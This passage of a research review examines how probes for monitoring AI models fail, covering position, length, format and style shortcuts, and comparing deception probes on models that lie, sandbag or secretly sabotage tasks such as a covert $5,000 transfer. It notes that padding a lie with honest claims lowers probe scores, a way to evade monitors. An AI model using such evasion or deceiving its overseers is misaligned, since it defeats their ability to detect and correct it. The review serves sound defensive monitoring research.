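The model therefore processed the risky and harmless image prompts differently, even when it would normally have answered both. But this experiment changed the model's behaviour without measuring how well a probe detects harmful prompts. A direction can push a model towards refusal but fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts when used as a probe. Testing transfer to images would mean training a probe on text alone, fixing its threshold, and measuring what fractions of harmful and harmless image prompts it flags. The threshold matters because adding any image may shift the last token's score, so the probe could rank image prompts correctly and still flag nearly all of them or none.

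## Whether a probe detects content or only position and format

A probe learns whatever best separates its two sets of training examples, which may be the position of a word, the length of a response or the layout of a prompt. Such a probe scores well on any test data with the same difference and fails when the difference disappears, so a high test score does not prove that a probe has found harmful content.

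### How pooling lets a cue into the score

The table shows how much four superficial differences would raise a response's pooled score. In the first three rows, the response has 150 tokens, which otherwise score 0.

| Difference | Mean of the final four tokens | Mean of all tokens | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock opening of 15 tokens that score 2 each | 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| A stock closing of 15 tokens that score 2 each | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
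| An informal style that adds 0.5 to every token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 300 tokens instead of 150, if scores rise by 0.01 per position | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Averaging dilutes a stock phrase, as it does a short harmful passage, but it keeps a style that runs through the whole text. Using only the final tokens leaves out the opening's scores, although attention can still carry information about the opening into the final tokens' activations. None of the three rules removes the effect of length in the last row, because the last token's position is the length of the response and the average position is about half of that. Attention pooling can learn to favour any of these cues, and EleutherAI's version also uses each token's position to compute its weights.

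### Hallucinated objects come late in captions

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) shows how well an object word's position alone can predict whether the object is hallucinated. The team asked six VLMs to describe 5,000 photographs and checked the objects in each caption against the dataset's labels. Seven detectors scored the first mention of each object. A baseline used only the number of tokens before that mention in the caption.

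| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC (%) | Share of score change due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | How unlikely the model found the word | 70.3 | – |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model was about the next word | 71.9 | – |
| Internal Confidence | How strongly the image tokens predict the word | 76.2 | – |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between the word and the closest image token | 73.2 | 20% |
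| GLSim | Similarity to relevant image tokens and the last prompt token | 79.5 | 67% |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 81.3 | 93% |
| PAS | Attention from the word to the earlier caption | 81.2 | 98% |
| Position | Tokens since the start of the caption | 79.7 | |
| Relative position | Position divided by the caption's length | 80.5 | |

Position beat five of the seven detectors on average and came within 1.6 points of the best. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, relative position scored 84.6% and beat all seven, but a monitor can compute it only after the caption is finished. In Gemma 4 E4B, position trailed the best detector by 8 points.

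A strong baseline doesn't prove that the detectors use position. If late words are wrong more often, a detector that checks them against the image will also give them higher scores. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the captions in two ways and scored the same objects again:

1. **Remove the earlier sentences.** This moves the object towards the start of the caption, but also deletes what those sentences said.
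2. **Replace the earlier sentences with neutral text.** Remarks about lighting or composition, matched roughly in length, remove the content but leave the object about where it was.

The change from removal minus the change from replacement estimates the effect of position. If removal lowers a score by 1.0 and replacement lowers it by 0.33, position accounts for 67% of the drop. The shares in the table come from LLaVA-1.5-13B and cover objects in the fifth sentence or later. They are estimates because the neutral sentences still carry some meaning. The two detectors based on the model's output probabilities instead rated objects as equally or more suspicious after the removal. Internal Confidence uses only the image tokens, so the caption cannot affect it.

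The definitions of SVAR and PAS help explain their high shares. Suppose a word attends equally to 600 image tokens and to every earlier token of the caption. After 10 caption tokens, the caption gets about 2% of the attention, and after 100 it gets 14%. As the caption grew, PAS would rise and attention to the image would fall, even if every object mentioned were real.

In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the captions and labels but replaced the photograph with a blank grey image. A detector that checks words against the photograph should fail under this change. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Internal Confidence and the two output-based detectors fell to chance or below, while SVAR and PAS lost little performance. Results differed in some other models. For example, SVAR did depend on the image in Qwen3-VL-8B, though less so in the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

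Position may predict hallucination because models describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are easier to get wrong, later. To break this pattern, Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, even on objects that appeared in both versions of the caption. Detectors based on similarity or on the image tokens did better. The drops were smaller for the three newer models of the six.

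### What carries over to trained probes

All seven detectors use fixed formulas, apart from a few settings such as the choice of layer, so the shares in the table do not apply to probes. But the link between position and hallucination is in the captions, so any detector can use it. A trained probe may be more likely to do so, because training favors any information that predicts the label. If activations contain information about position, a linear probe can use it even if nobody explicitly included position in the formula.

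In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on position and the detectors' scores. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which gives more weight to rare positives than AUROC does. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone reached about 0.51. Adding SVAR and PAS raised this only to 0.53, but adding the other five detectors as well raised it to 0.71. Internal signals can therefore improve prediction well beyond position alone, and comparing them with the position-only baseline shows which ones do.

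For a probe that gives one score per response, response length is the nearest equivalent to position. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested VLMs that interpret chest X-rays and found that the length of a response predicted whether it contained a hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and 0.908 for the most predictable one. Length did not predict hallucinations in short answers to specific questions (AUROC 0.449). *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors in text-only models.

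Response length legitimately predicts hallucinations in such data, since a longer response has more room for errors. But a probe that has learned only length provides no information beyond the token count. Suppose half of all responses are short and half are long, and that 20% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones contain a hallucination. A detector that reports only whether a response is short or long has an AUROC of 0.80 over all responses, but 0.50, which is chance, among responses in the same length class.

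### Benchmark layouts and answer templates

Format can also mislead a probe that reads only the last token. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova matched the lengths of the questions and chats, trained linear probes on the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, and then rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests. Rewriting the chats in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

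When Devbunova trained the probe on both formats in both classes, the error on rewritten chats fell to 7.2%. This shows that varied training data can stop a probe from relying on layout. The result is weaker evidence that the probe learned to recognise tests, because it was trained and scored on prompts from the same collections. For instance, the conversational "tests" all came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset by its subject matter.

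A September 2026 experiment on deception probes, again using only text, compared the effect of a template under two pooling rules. The experimenter used 287 role-played responses, some honest and some deceptive, to train one linear probe on activations averaged over whole responses and another on averages over the final four tokens. The experimenter then tested how well each probe ranked 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some of them from a model that was sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. A second version of the test replaced each response with one fixed sentence stating the chosen answer.

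| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.448). Neither probe worked with the template, since both tended to score deceptive answers lower than honest ones. Even so, a standard format might appear to help deception probes if someone tested only whole-response averages, or to hurt them if someone tested only the final tokens.

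Besides changing the format, the template deleted the reasoning on which each response's label was based and left only the chosen answer. A probe that detects deception in the wording should therefore score about 0.5. The remaining gap probably comes from the chosen answer or from the prompt, which every response token can attend to.

The evidence is narrow because the confirmatory test used one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and one template, which always put the answer near the end. The test also reused Apollo Research's datasets instead of collecting new responses. Each pooling rule had its own probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference arose in training or in scoring. In earlier exploratory runs, removing only the markup tags had little effect, and the template barely changed the whole-response result in Gemma 2 9B.

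### Changes of style and shared instructions

A probe can also depend on the style of its training examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested this with text-only inputs on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and a linear probe on the final response token separated the two cases with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The paper then introduced eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm.

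| Training data | Test data | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral style and four others | The four remaining styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The larger model's probe fell to chance on average, but training on four styles restored nearly all of its accuracy on four unseen styles. The activations therefore contained a signal that survived changes of style, but the neutral examples had not forced the probe to learn it. The two rows cover different sets of styles, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the gain. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reads only the final token in these tests, so they don't show whether averaging over tokens would have been more robust to changes of style.

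The recovery doesn't prove that the probe detects deception either, because a probe could score well by detecting the instruction in the system prompt. The label followed that instruction in every style, and in 29–41% of the "deceptive" cases the model may not have deceived, because it sometimes gave the right answer anyway.

A probe can detect the instruction even when the system prompt is left out of the pooled span. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers inserted responses that contained no claims, so none of them could be a lie. Probes on activations pooled over those responses still separated honest from deceptive instructions, presumably because attention had carried information about the instruction into the response tokens.

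von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed the clue from the system prompt. They first collected true answers from models acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone predicts these labels perfectly. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt and ran the probes again. These are the results for three earlier probes and their own in Llama 3.3 70B:

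| Probe | AUROC, original prompts | AUROC, shared prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Facts, including true answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The third probe was trained on pairs of answers that shared a prompt, which may explain why it held up. But under the shared prompt, a true answer is out of character, so it is also less likely and disobeys the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues found that nearly all the earlier probes tracked obedience. When the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it, the first three probes in the table scored between 0.03 and 0.17. Their own probe scored 1.00, but they had designed its training data to separate truth from obedience.

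### Safety labels that one modality gives away

In VLMs, the image or the request alone may reveal the label. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited five public benchmarks of situations where safety should depend on both. For example, a question about how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled. In three of the benchmarks, simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe cases with AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00, without any VLM.

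Colours were little help on the other two benchmarks, but linear probes on the average of the image tokens reached 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen images. The image came before the request, so those probes could not have used what the user asked. A mean-pooled probe can therefore look like a good detector of dangerous requests on these benchmarks while using only the image. Question types may have leaked in the hallucination tests by Kogilathota and colleagues, which would be a similar problem on the text side.

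A probe on the last prompt token may rely on only one input, even though that token can reflect both the image and the text. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with a harmless and a harmful request, so that the image alone could not predict the label. A last-token probe in Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.939, but a probe trained with a plain grey canvas in place of every photograph reached 0.965. The pairing had removed the image shortcut but left a text shortcut. Explicit hazard words don't fully explain that shortcut, because the grey-canvas probe reached 0.976 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 listed hazard terms.

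Zhang and colleagues then built groups of four cases by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A probe that uses only one modality gives the unsafe case the same score as one of the others, so it can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. The last-token probes ranked it first in 95.8% of groups in Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% in a smaller model, SmolVLM2-2.2B.

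A probe can pass even this test without the model having combined the two inputs. Probes on image and text activations that the model had computed separately scored 93.0% and 85.9%. Simple addition could explain these scores. If a hazardous scene adds 1 to the probe's output and a request to act adds 1, the unsafe case gets 2 and the others get 0 or 1. This supports averaging image and text activations separately, at least for ranking. On other benchmarks the probes had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.67, so passing the control does not make a probe a reliable monitor.

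### Controls for a readout comparison

These failures suggest controls for comparing readouts. The controls should apply to every pooling rule in the comparison, since a cue that barely affects one rule can dominate another.

| Control | Reason for it | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Position-only and length-only baselines | Errors may cluster late in a response or in long ones | The probe barely beats the baseline |
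| Matched lengths | Every common pooling rule can pass length into the score | AUROC falls after matching |
| Template and style swaps | The two classes may come from sources with different layouts | Scores follow the new format instead of the label |
| Image removal or swap | The text may predict the label without the image | A probe trained without images does as well |
| A stated token mask for training and testing | A change of tokens changes both the cues and the probe | The ranking of readouts changes with the mask |

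The baselines are easy to run because they need only token counts and labels. A position baseline suits probes that score single words, and a length baseline suits probes that score whole responses. Fitting a logistic regression on both the baseline and the probe's score shows whether the probe adds anything. Developers can also report results by length, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does. Its detector scored 0.955 to 0.980 in each quarter of the length range, and 0.865 in the longest tenth, which had only 31 examples.

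To match lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark prompts into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chats from each. Before matching, the median benchmark prompt had 248 characters and the median chat had 113. For a VLM, the data also need matching on the number of image tokens and, if the probe scores single tokens, on the position of the harmful passage. Matched data no longer represent real traffic, so thresholds and false alarm rates must still come from an unmatched sample.

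A template swap should change the layout but keep the content that determines the label. The sandbagging experiment did not do this, because its template deleted the evidence along with the format. A better version would keep the reasoning and move the answer, or put honest and deceptive responses into each other's layouts. To control for differences in instructions, researchers can place honest and deceptive responses after the same system prompt. Testing the probe on styles held out of training then shows whether it has learned more than the styles it saw.

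A blank image can itself change a model's behavior, so it is not a neutral substitute for a photograph. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that adding a blank image to 100 harmless requests raised the number Qwen3-VL-8B refused from 44 to 81. With no image present, adding the average change that the blank image makes to the last prompt token's activation raised the number to 65. A fixed last-token probe's output could therefore change because of the blank image itself. It is safer to train a separate probe on blank-image prompts and compare its AUROC with the original's.

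A different photograph can be swapped in instead of a blank image, but a change in the probe's score does not by itself show that the probe uses the image well. Zhang and colleagues replaced or swapped requests on the public benchmarks, where the labels did not depend on the request, and 6–32% of a fixed probe's decisions still flipped. The test set should therefore include some swaps that change the correct label and some that don't, and the probe's decision should change only when the label does.

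The mask should list every included token, including special tokens. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studies VLM answers that do not depend on the image and specifies three masks: the response text, the image tokens plus the response's last special token, and the image tokens plus the response text. Many of its examples are pairs with the same image and a reworded question. Because the image comes before the question, a probe using the second mask can distinguish the two examples in a pair only through the special token, and averaging dilutes that token's effect.

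Stating the mask also lets a developer separate the effects of training and scoring. With two masks, the developer can train one probe on each and test both probes on both masks, which gives four results. If the results depend mainly on the test mask, the cue enters during scoring, and if they depend mainly on the training mask, the two probes learned different directions. The sandbagging experiment has only the two results in which the training and test masks match, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

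## Which tokens a deception monitor should read

A deception monitor has to detect a mismatch between what the model has worked out and what it writes. A request for a weapon recipe contains words that make it harmful, so a monitor can look for those tokens, but a lie may contain no such words. "The light was green" is honest if the model detected a green light and deceptive if it detected a red one. A model can also conceal something without writing anything false. Signs of the mismatch could appear before, within or after a false sentence. Nearly all the evidence on where to look comes from text-only models.

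### Before, during and after the lie

A deception monitor that reads the end of the prompt may be reading too early. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tracked an internal signal of what a customer was entitled to in two models, under honest and deceptive instructions. The signal looked similar under both sets of instructions when the customer asked the question, but by the final decision it was weaker under the deceptive ones.

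Where the signal appears in the response depends on what makes the response a lie. Bajwa and Poesio distinguish two cases, using test sets from earlier work. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions of a scenario have the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer a lie. Every response token comes after that background, so any of them could carry the signal. In Roleplaying, the two versions share the scenario and question but have different answers. Under causal attention, their activations are identical until the first word that differs, so no earlier token can separate them.

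A signal can also persist after the lie, because later tokens can attend to the lie's tokens. But there may be no signal to find. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared a model that hid its hostility with one that justified it as right. A probe could distinguish only the first from an ordinary model, which the paper attributes to the second showing no sign of internal conflict. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the more general problem that models may have no single mechanism active in every lie.

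Some researchers therefore define a separate target for each kind of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) does this for falsification, concealment and equivocation by tool-using agents, and reads the activations at the tokens where the agent reports on its work.

### Apollo's probe and the average over a response

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues set the pattern for most later work in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained a logistic regression on pairs of examples from Llama 3.3 70B. The model's reply was the same statement of fact in both examples of a pair, but one system prompt told the model to pretend to be honest and the other told it to pretend to be deceptive.

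The training left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe would have to learn from the effect of the instruction and could not use the truth of the finished sentence. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give the example of a reply cut off after "The blue whale is the", which the model could still finish truthfully or falsely.

In use, the probe scored every response token and averaged the scores. The tests included a trading agent that concealed its use of an insider tip, a model that deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, and characters with a reason to lie, such as a car salesman. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

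Ordinary chat is an easy comparison for a deception probe. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the same study, reports that the probe fired far less on chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect deception as a subject. By contrast, a second probe, trained on role-play scenarios, separated deceptive responses well from honest ones but not from unrelated chat.

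The threshold was also wrong. The released code set it at the 99th percentile of single-token scores, pooled over all the chat responses, although the monitor flags responses by their average score. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the published detection rate only by copying this apparent error. When they set the threshold on response averages, detection on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%.

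The direction of this change is surprising, because averages usually vary less than single tokens, which would make the original threshold too strict. Short responses with high averages may explain it. Suppose 980 chat responses each have 200 tokens that all score 0, and 20 each have five tokens that all score 3. The high-scoring tokens are only 0.05% of the total, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0. But 2% of the responses average more than 0, twice the intended false alarm rate. A probe that pools over a response therefore needs a threshold set on pooled scores.

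Apollo Research also describes a failure in which the token scores look reasonable but averaging them misclassifies the response. This can happen when a response contains a short lie surrounded by honest text, which pulls its average score below that of an honest answer to an awkward question. A different pooling rule could fix this error, but not another that Apollo Research lists, in which the probe fires on an honest confession of an earlier deception.

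### Averages against peaks and single claims

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, tested whether other ways of reading Apollo's probes would do better, and whether the scores help a monitor that can already read the text. They compared:

- the average over the full response
- the highest token score
- the average over the response's critical claim alone
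- the final token after the question "Are you deceptive?" and the answer "No", or after "Are you honest?" and "Yes"
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a monitor, with or without the probe's token scores
- a combination of Sonnet's score and the full average

The five test sets covered AI Liar, insider trading, deliberate underperformance, code with hidden flaws, and lies diluted with honest claims. According to the poster for *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, the full average and Sonnet reasoning about the probe scores were the two strongest methods overall. The full average reached a mean AUROC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a nominal 1% false positive rate. That threshold may have the same flaw as the original, since the probes came from Apollo.

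Reading a single token did worse than averaging across tokens. The researchers conclude that the probes detect deception well in whole responses but poorly in single statements. This may be because each training reply follows an instruction that applies to all of it. Every token therefore gets the same label, and the probe isn't trained to distinguish a false claim from the honest claim next to it. If so, averaging works because it combines many weak signals of a general intention.

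But the average score fell as the researchers appended more honest claims to a lie. A model could do the same to avoid detection. Switching to the peak score would not fix a probe that scores single statements poorly. That probe would need training on labels for individual claims, much as the harm monitors in earlier sections needed a loss suited to peaks.

Giving Sonnet the probe scores generally improved its verdicts, except on the flawed code, where it did better without them. Parrack and colleagues call the overall gains weak but encouraging.

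### Why token choice explained so little in 2,000 probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of Apollo's type on Gemma 2 9B. They varied four things: the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens read. They then used analysis of variance, which splits the differences in AUROC into shares due to each factor:

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
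| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These figures are weak evidence about pooling in general. The experiment compared five subsets of token positions: the first five, the first ten, all but the last ten, all but the last five, and the chat-template tokens alone. It did not compare the mean with a maximum or learned weights. The training replies were also short statements that followed the instruction, so attention could carry the instruction to every position. It makes sense that the choice of positions hardly matters in such data. It could matter much more for a long response with one lie.

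Each factor's share also depends on how widely the researchers varied that factor. The comparison used only 150 validation examples from three test sets, whereas the full evaluation had ten.

The choice of prompts still matters when comparing readouts. With Apollo's original prompts, the average AUROC over the ten sets was 0.689. Choosing one better pair of prompts raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each set with hindsight raised it to 0.797. Probes trained on the same kind of data as the test sets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so averages over response tokens did contain the information needed to detect deception. The other probes mostly failed because they had learned the wrong direction for the type of deception.

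In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions that favoured protecting the company. The original probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, but a probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified it correctly. This resembles von Klinski and colleagues' finding that many lie detectors track obedience.

### Last token, mean and attention on the same model

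Bajwa and Poesio compared three pooling rules on Llama 3.1 8B. For last-token and mean pooling, they tried two ways of finding a direction, logistic regression and the difference between class averages. For the third, they used an attention probe.

On the two deception test sets combined, logistic regression with mean pooling did best, with an AUROC of 0.722. On the last token, a difference-of-means probe reached 0.696 and logistic regression only 0.571. The choice of method therefore changed the last-token AUROC by 0.125, much more than the 0.026 gap between the best mean-pooled probe and the best last-token probe.

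Scores differed widely between the datasets behind the combined figure. On AI Liar, four of the five probes scored above 0.95, while on Roleplaying the best probe scored 0.706. AI Liar resembles the training data in that only the system prompt distinguishes honest from deceptive examples. A probe may therefore score highly on it because information about the scenario reaches the answer, not because the probe detects a lie. AI Liar also has only 54 examples.

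For two other behaviours, the best rule depended on where the data put the evidence:

- **High-stakes requests:** Logistic regression on the mean led with 0.774, followed by attention at 0.755. The last-token probes scored about 0.69. The stakes usually depend on the whole situation.
- **Sycophancy:** The model either agreed with a user's false claim or stated the truth. The replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word, so a last-token probe led with 0.879 and the mean-pooled probes came last. The attention probe stayed competitive, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer word.

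Attention was the safest of the three rules across these two behaviours, although it was not the best for either. The deception training examples had a median of only six eligible tokens, so an attention probe had little chance to learn which tokens to weight in a longer response. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layer using mean pooling, which may have favoured that rule.

### Reading the answer to "did you lie?"

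Adding a follow-up question can avoid the need to find the lie. Apollo Research appended a question asking whether the last response was deceptive, followed by the answer "No", and trained a probe on the resulting activations. The probe separated deceptive responses from unrelated chat almost perfectly.

This seems to contradict the weak single-token results of Parrack and colleagues. Training may explain part of the difference. According to Cooney and colleagues, Parrack's team used a probe that was not trained on follow-up questions. As earlier sections showed, a direction learned at one position can fail at another.

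Cooney and colleagues trained a probe for the answer token. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep lying, and asked "did you lie?" after each response. They compared it with Apollo's averaging probe on ordinary models instructed to lie and on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw. These organisms had habits such as inventing citations or assuming the user's gender, and denied them when asked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so chance is 0.5.

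| Probe | Measure | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Answer to "did you lie?" | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Average over the response | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Answer to "did you lie?" | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The follow-up probe looks better on the trained liars at a fixed threshold, but the two probes have the same AUROC. Much of its advantage may come from a threshold that transferred better from ordinary chat rather than from ranking lies better. Both results are too weak to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

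The wording of the question made little difference on average. Asking about honesty or truthfulness instead of lying lowered the median balanced accuracy across a range of models from 0.82 to 0.79, though it raised accuracy for some models.

### A probe that learns positions and layers

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, combined the follow-up question with learned pooling and far more training data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the final response contains a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes to be false. They mostly limited the training data to cases where the conversation itself shows this, such as when an assistant misreports what a tool returned.

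About three quarters of the examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a short reply. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive. An honest reply can follow a lie, so the probe has to use the earlier conversation to classify the reply.

Their most flexible design, the axial probe, is a small transformer. It works in four steps:

1. **Collect.** Take activations from six layers, between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, at every token of the final user and assistant turns.
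2. **Compress.** Reduce each activation to 256 numbers and add a label for its layer.
3. **Mix.** In each of four blocks, let every token attend to itself and earlier tokens within the same layer, then let the six layers at each token attend to one another.
4. **Score.** Read the result at the final token.

When the researchers test a response, they append a question and a one-word reply that they write themselves. The axial probe learns weights over the tokens in these final two turns, not over the original response, so the language model's attention has to carry information about the response into those tokens.

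They also score the conversation twice, once with "Yes." and once with "No." as the reply to "Did you respond truthfully?", and take the difference. Suppose the subject of the conversation adds c to any score, a false reply adds 2 and a true reply subtracts 2. After a lie, "Yes" is false and scores c + 2, while "No" is true and scores c − 2, so the difference is 4. After an honest response, the difference is −4. The subject's effect cancels in both cases.

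A second design, called EFC, joins the six layers at each token, then computes the mean and covariance of the features over tokens. The covariance describes how the features vary together from token to token, so it keeps some of the differences between positions that an average discards. The table compares both designs with probes that read only the last token, one per layer. The parameter counts and the FIBS results are for Qwen3.5-397B.

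| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters | AUROC on unseen FIBS examples | AUROC on sabotage by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last | 25,000 | 0.925 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | Last | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 0.94 |
| EFC | Final two turns | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| Axial | Final two turns | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The last column comes from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent secretly pursues a side task while doing what the user asked. In one case, it pays a user's friends for a holiday and also transfers $5,000 to a stranger. The probes had to flag each step from the first harmful one onwards.

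EFC beat the last-token neural network with half the parameters, so size alone does not explain its lead. But EFC and the axial probe also combine the layers before scoring, whereas the others score each layer separately. The FIBS figures for the last-token probes are averages of single-layer results, so they understate how well those probes can do together. The probes' validation loss was also still falling at the highest learning rate in the search, so better training might narrow the gap.

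Results were closer on the other large models, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, where all four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. At a 1% false positive rate, the linear last-token probe caught more harmful steps than the other designs on Nemotron-3 Ultra, while on Qwen3.5-397B, EFC caught 73% and the axial probe 50%. Learning to combine positions therefore helped in some cases, but no design was best in every case.

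Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared reading after a question with reading the answer itself, using politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China sometimes make false statements. On the larger Qwen models, every probe did better with the question and the Yes–No difference. The comparison is biased towards the question, because most of the training examples contained one.

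Some lies, such as a model's false denial that it has a hidden goal, cannot be recognised from the text. On eight model organisms, mostly those of Cooney and colleagues, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" reached 0.913. The follow-up question apparently helped here, but the probe added nothing on average. On SHADE-Arena, by contrast, the best probe detected more harmful steps than the model's own answer.

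### Choosing between the three approaches

Averaging activations over the response is the best-supported starting point when a developer has only a small set of honest and deceptive examples. It needs no extra text, and it was the strongest simple readout in two of the direct comparisons. In a VLM, averaging over only the response also keeps image tokens out. However, the average can miss a short lie in a long response, and it depends on response length. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that a few components dominate averaged activations from a model's responses, and that the largest tracks response length.

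A follow-up question works better when the lie's position is unknown or the lie depends on a fact the response never mentions. The developer should train the probe on such questions and compare its output with the model's own "Yes" or "No". Tillman and Mossing warned that the question can alert a model that is trying to hide something.

Learning which positions to read makes sense with a large and varied training set. However, the strong results in *Telling FIBS* come from learning positions within an appended exchange. The only evidence on deception for learned weights over the response is a small experiment by Bajwa and Poesio, where the mean did better. Averaging the response and reading a follow-up answer can also serve as two separate measurements, since the average depends on signs of intent while the model writes and the follow-up depends on what the model represents afterwards.

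### No test yet on images

A literature search in December 2026 found no published test of a probe for deliberate misreports by a VLM. Work on "multimodal deception detection", such as *DecepGPT* (2026), is usually about detecting human liars from their faces and voices. *Anatomy of a Lie* (2026) is about hallucinations in VLMs, despite its title. The work of Ben-Levi and colleagues is more relevant, but they look for answers that change little when the image is removed, which can happen without any intention to mislead.

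The missing test would separate a model that sees an image correctly and misreports it from one that misperceives it and reports its mistake honestly. A traffic light that is either red or green allows all four combinations:

| | Model reports what it saw | Model reports the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the right colour | Honest and true | Deceptive and false |
| Saw the wrong colour | Honest and false | Deceptive and true |

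The second row is essential because a probe that only detects whether a statement is false would separate the two cells of the first row perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. With equal numbers of examples in all four cells, its AUROC for deception would be 0.5.

Researchers could build the test in four steps:

1. **Establish what the model sees.** Ask for the colour ten times in a neutral setting and keep only photographs that get the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this ten-out-of-ten rule for text questions. Repeat without the photograph, and drop cases where the model still names a colour.
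2. **Add a reason to lie.** Make the model an insurance assistant whose client gets paid only if the light was a particular colour. Favour red and green equally often, so that the word in the answer does not reveal the label.
3. **Sample honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt.** Keep photographs that produce both. This prevents the probe from relying on different instructions.
4. **Balance the images.** Models will misperceive small or blurred lights more often. Match the two rows on image resolution and size of the light, or a probe could learn to recognise a poor photograph.

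The third step helps check the experiment for errors. Two answers to the same prompt share every activation up to the last prompt token, including those of the image. A probe that reads only those positions must therefore give both answers the same score, and any difference would indicate an error. Testing whether intent is visible before the response would require a second version of the experiment in which the incentive varies between prompts.

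Researchers should compare probes that read the response at the colour word, at the last token, and through a mean, a windowed maximum or learned attention over its tokens. They should also test a follow-up question such as "Did you report the colour you saw?", using a probe trained on that kind of question. If the model reasons before answering, they should report results with and without the reasoning tokens, because the model may write out a plan to lie there in plain words.

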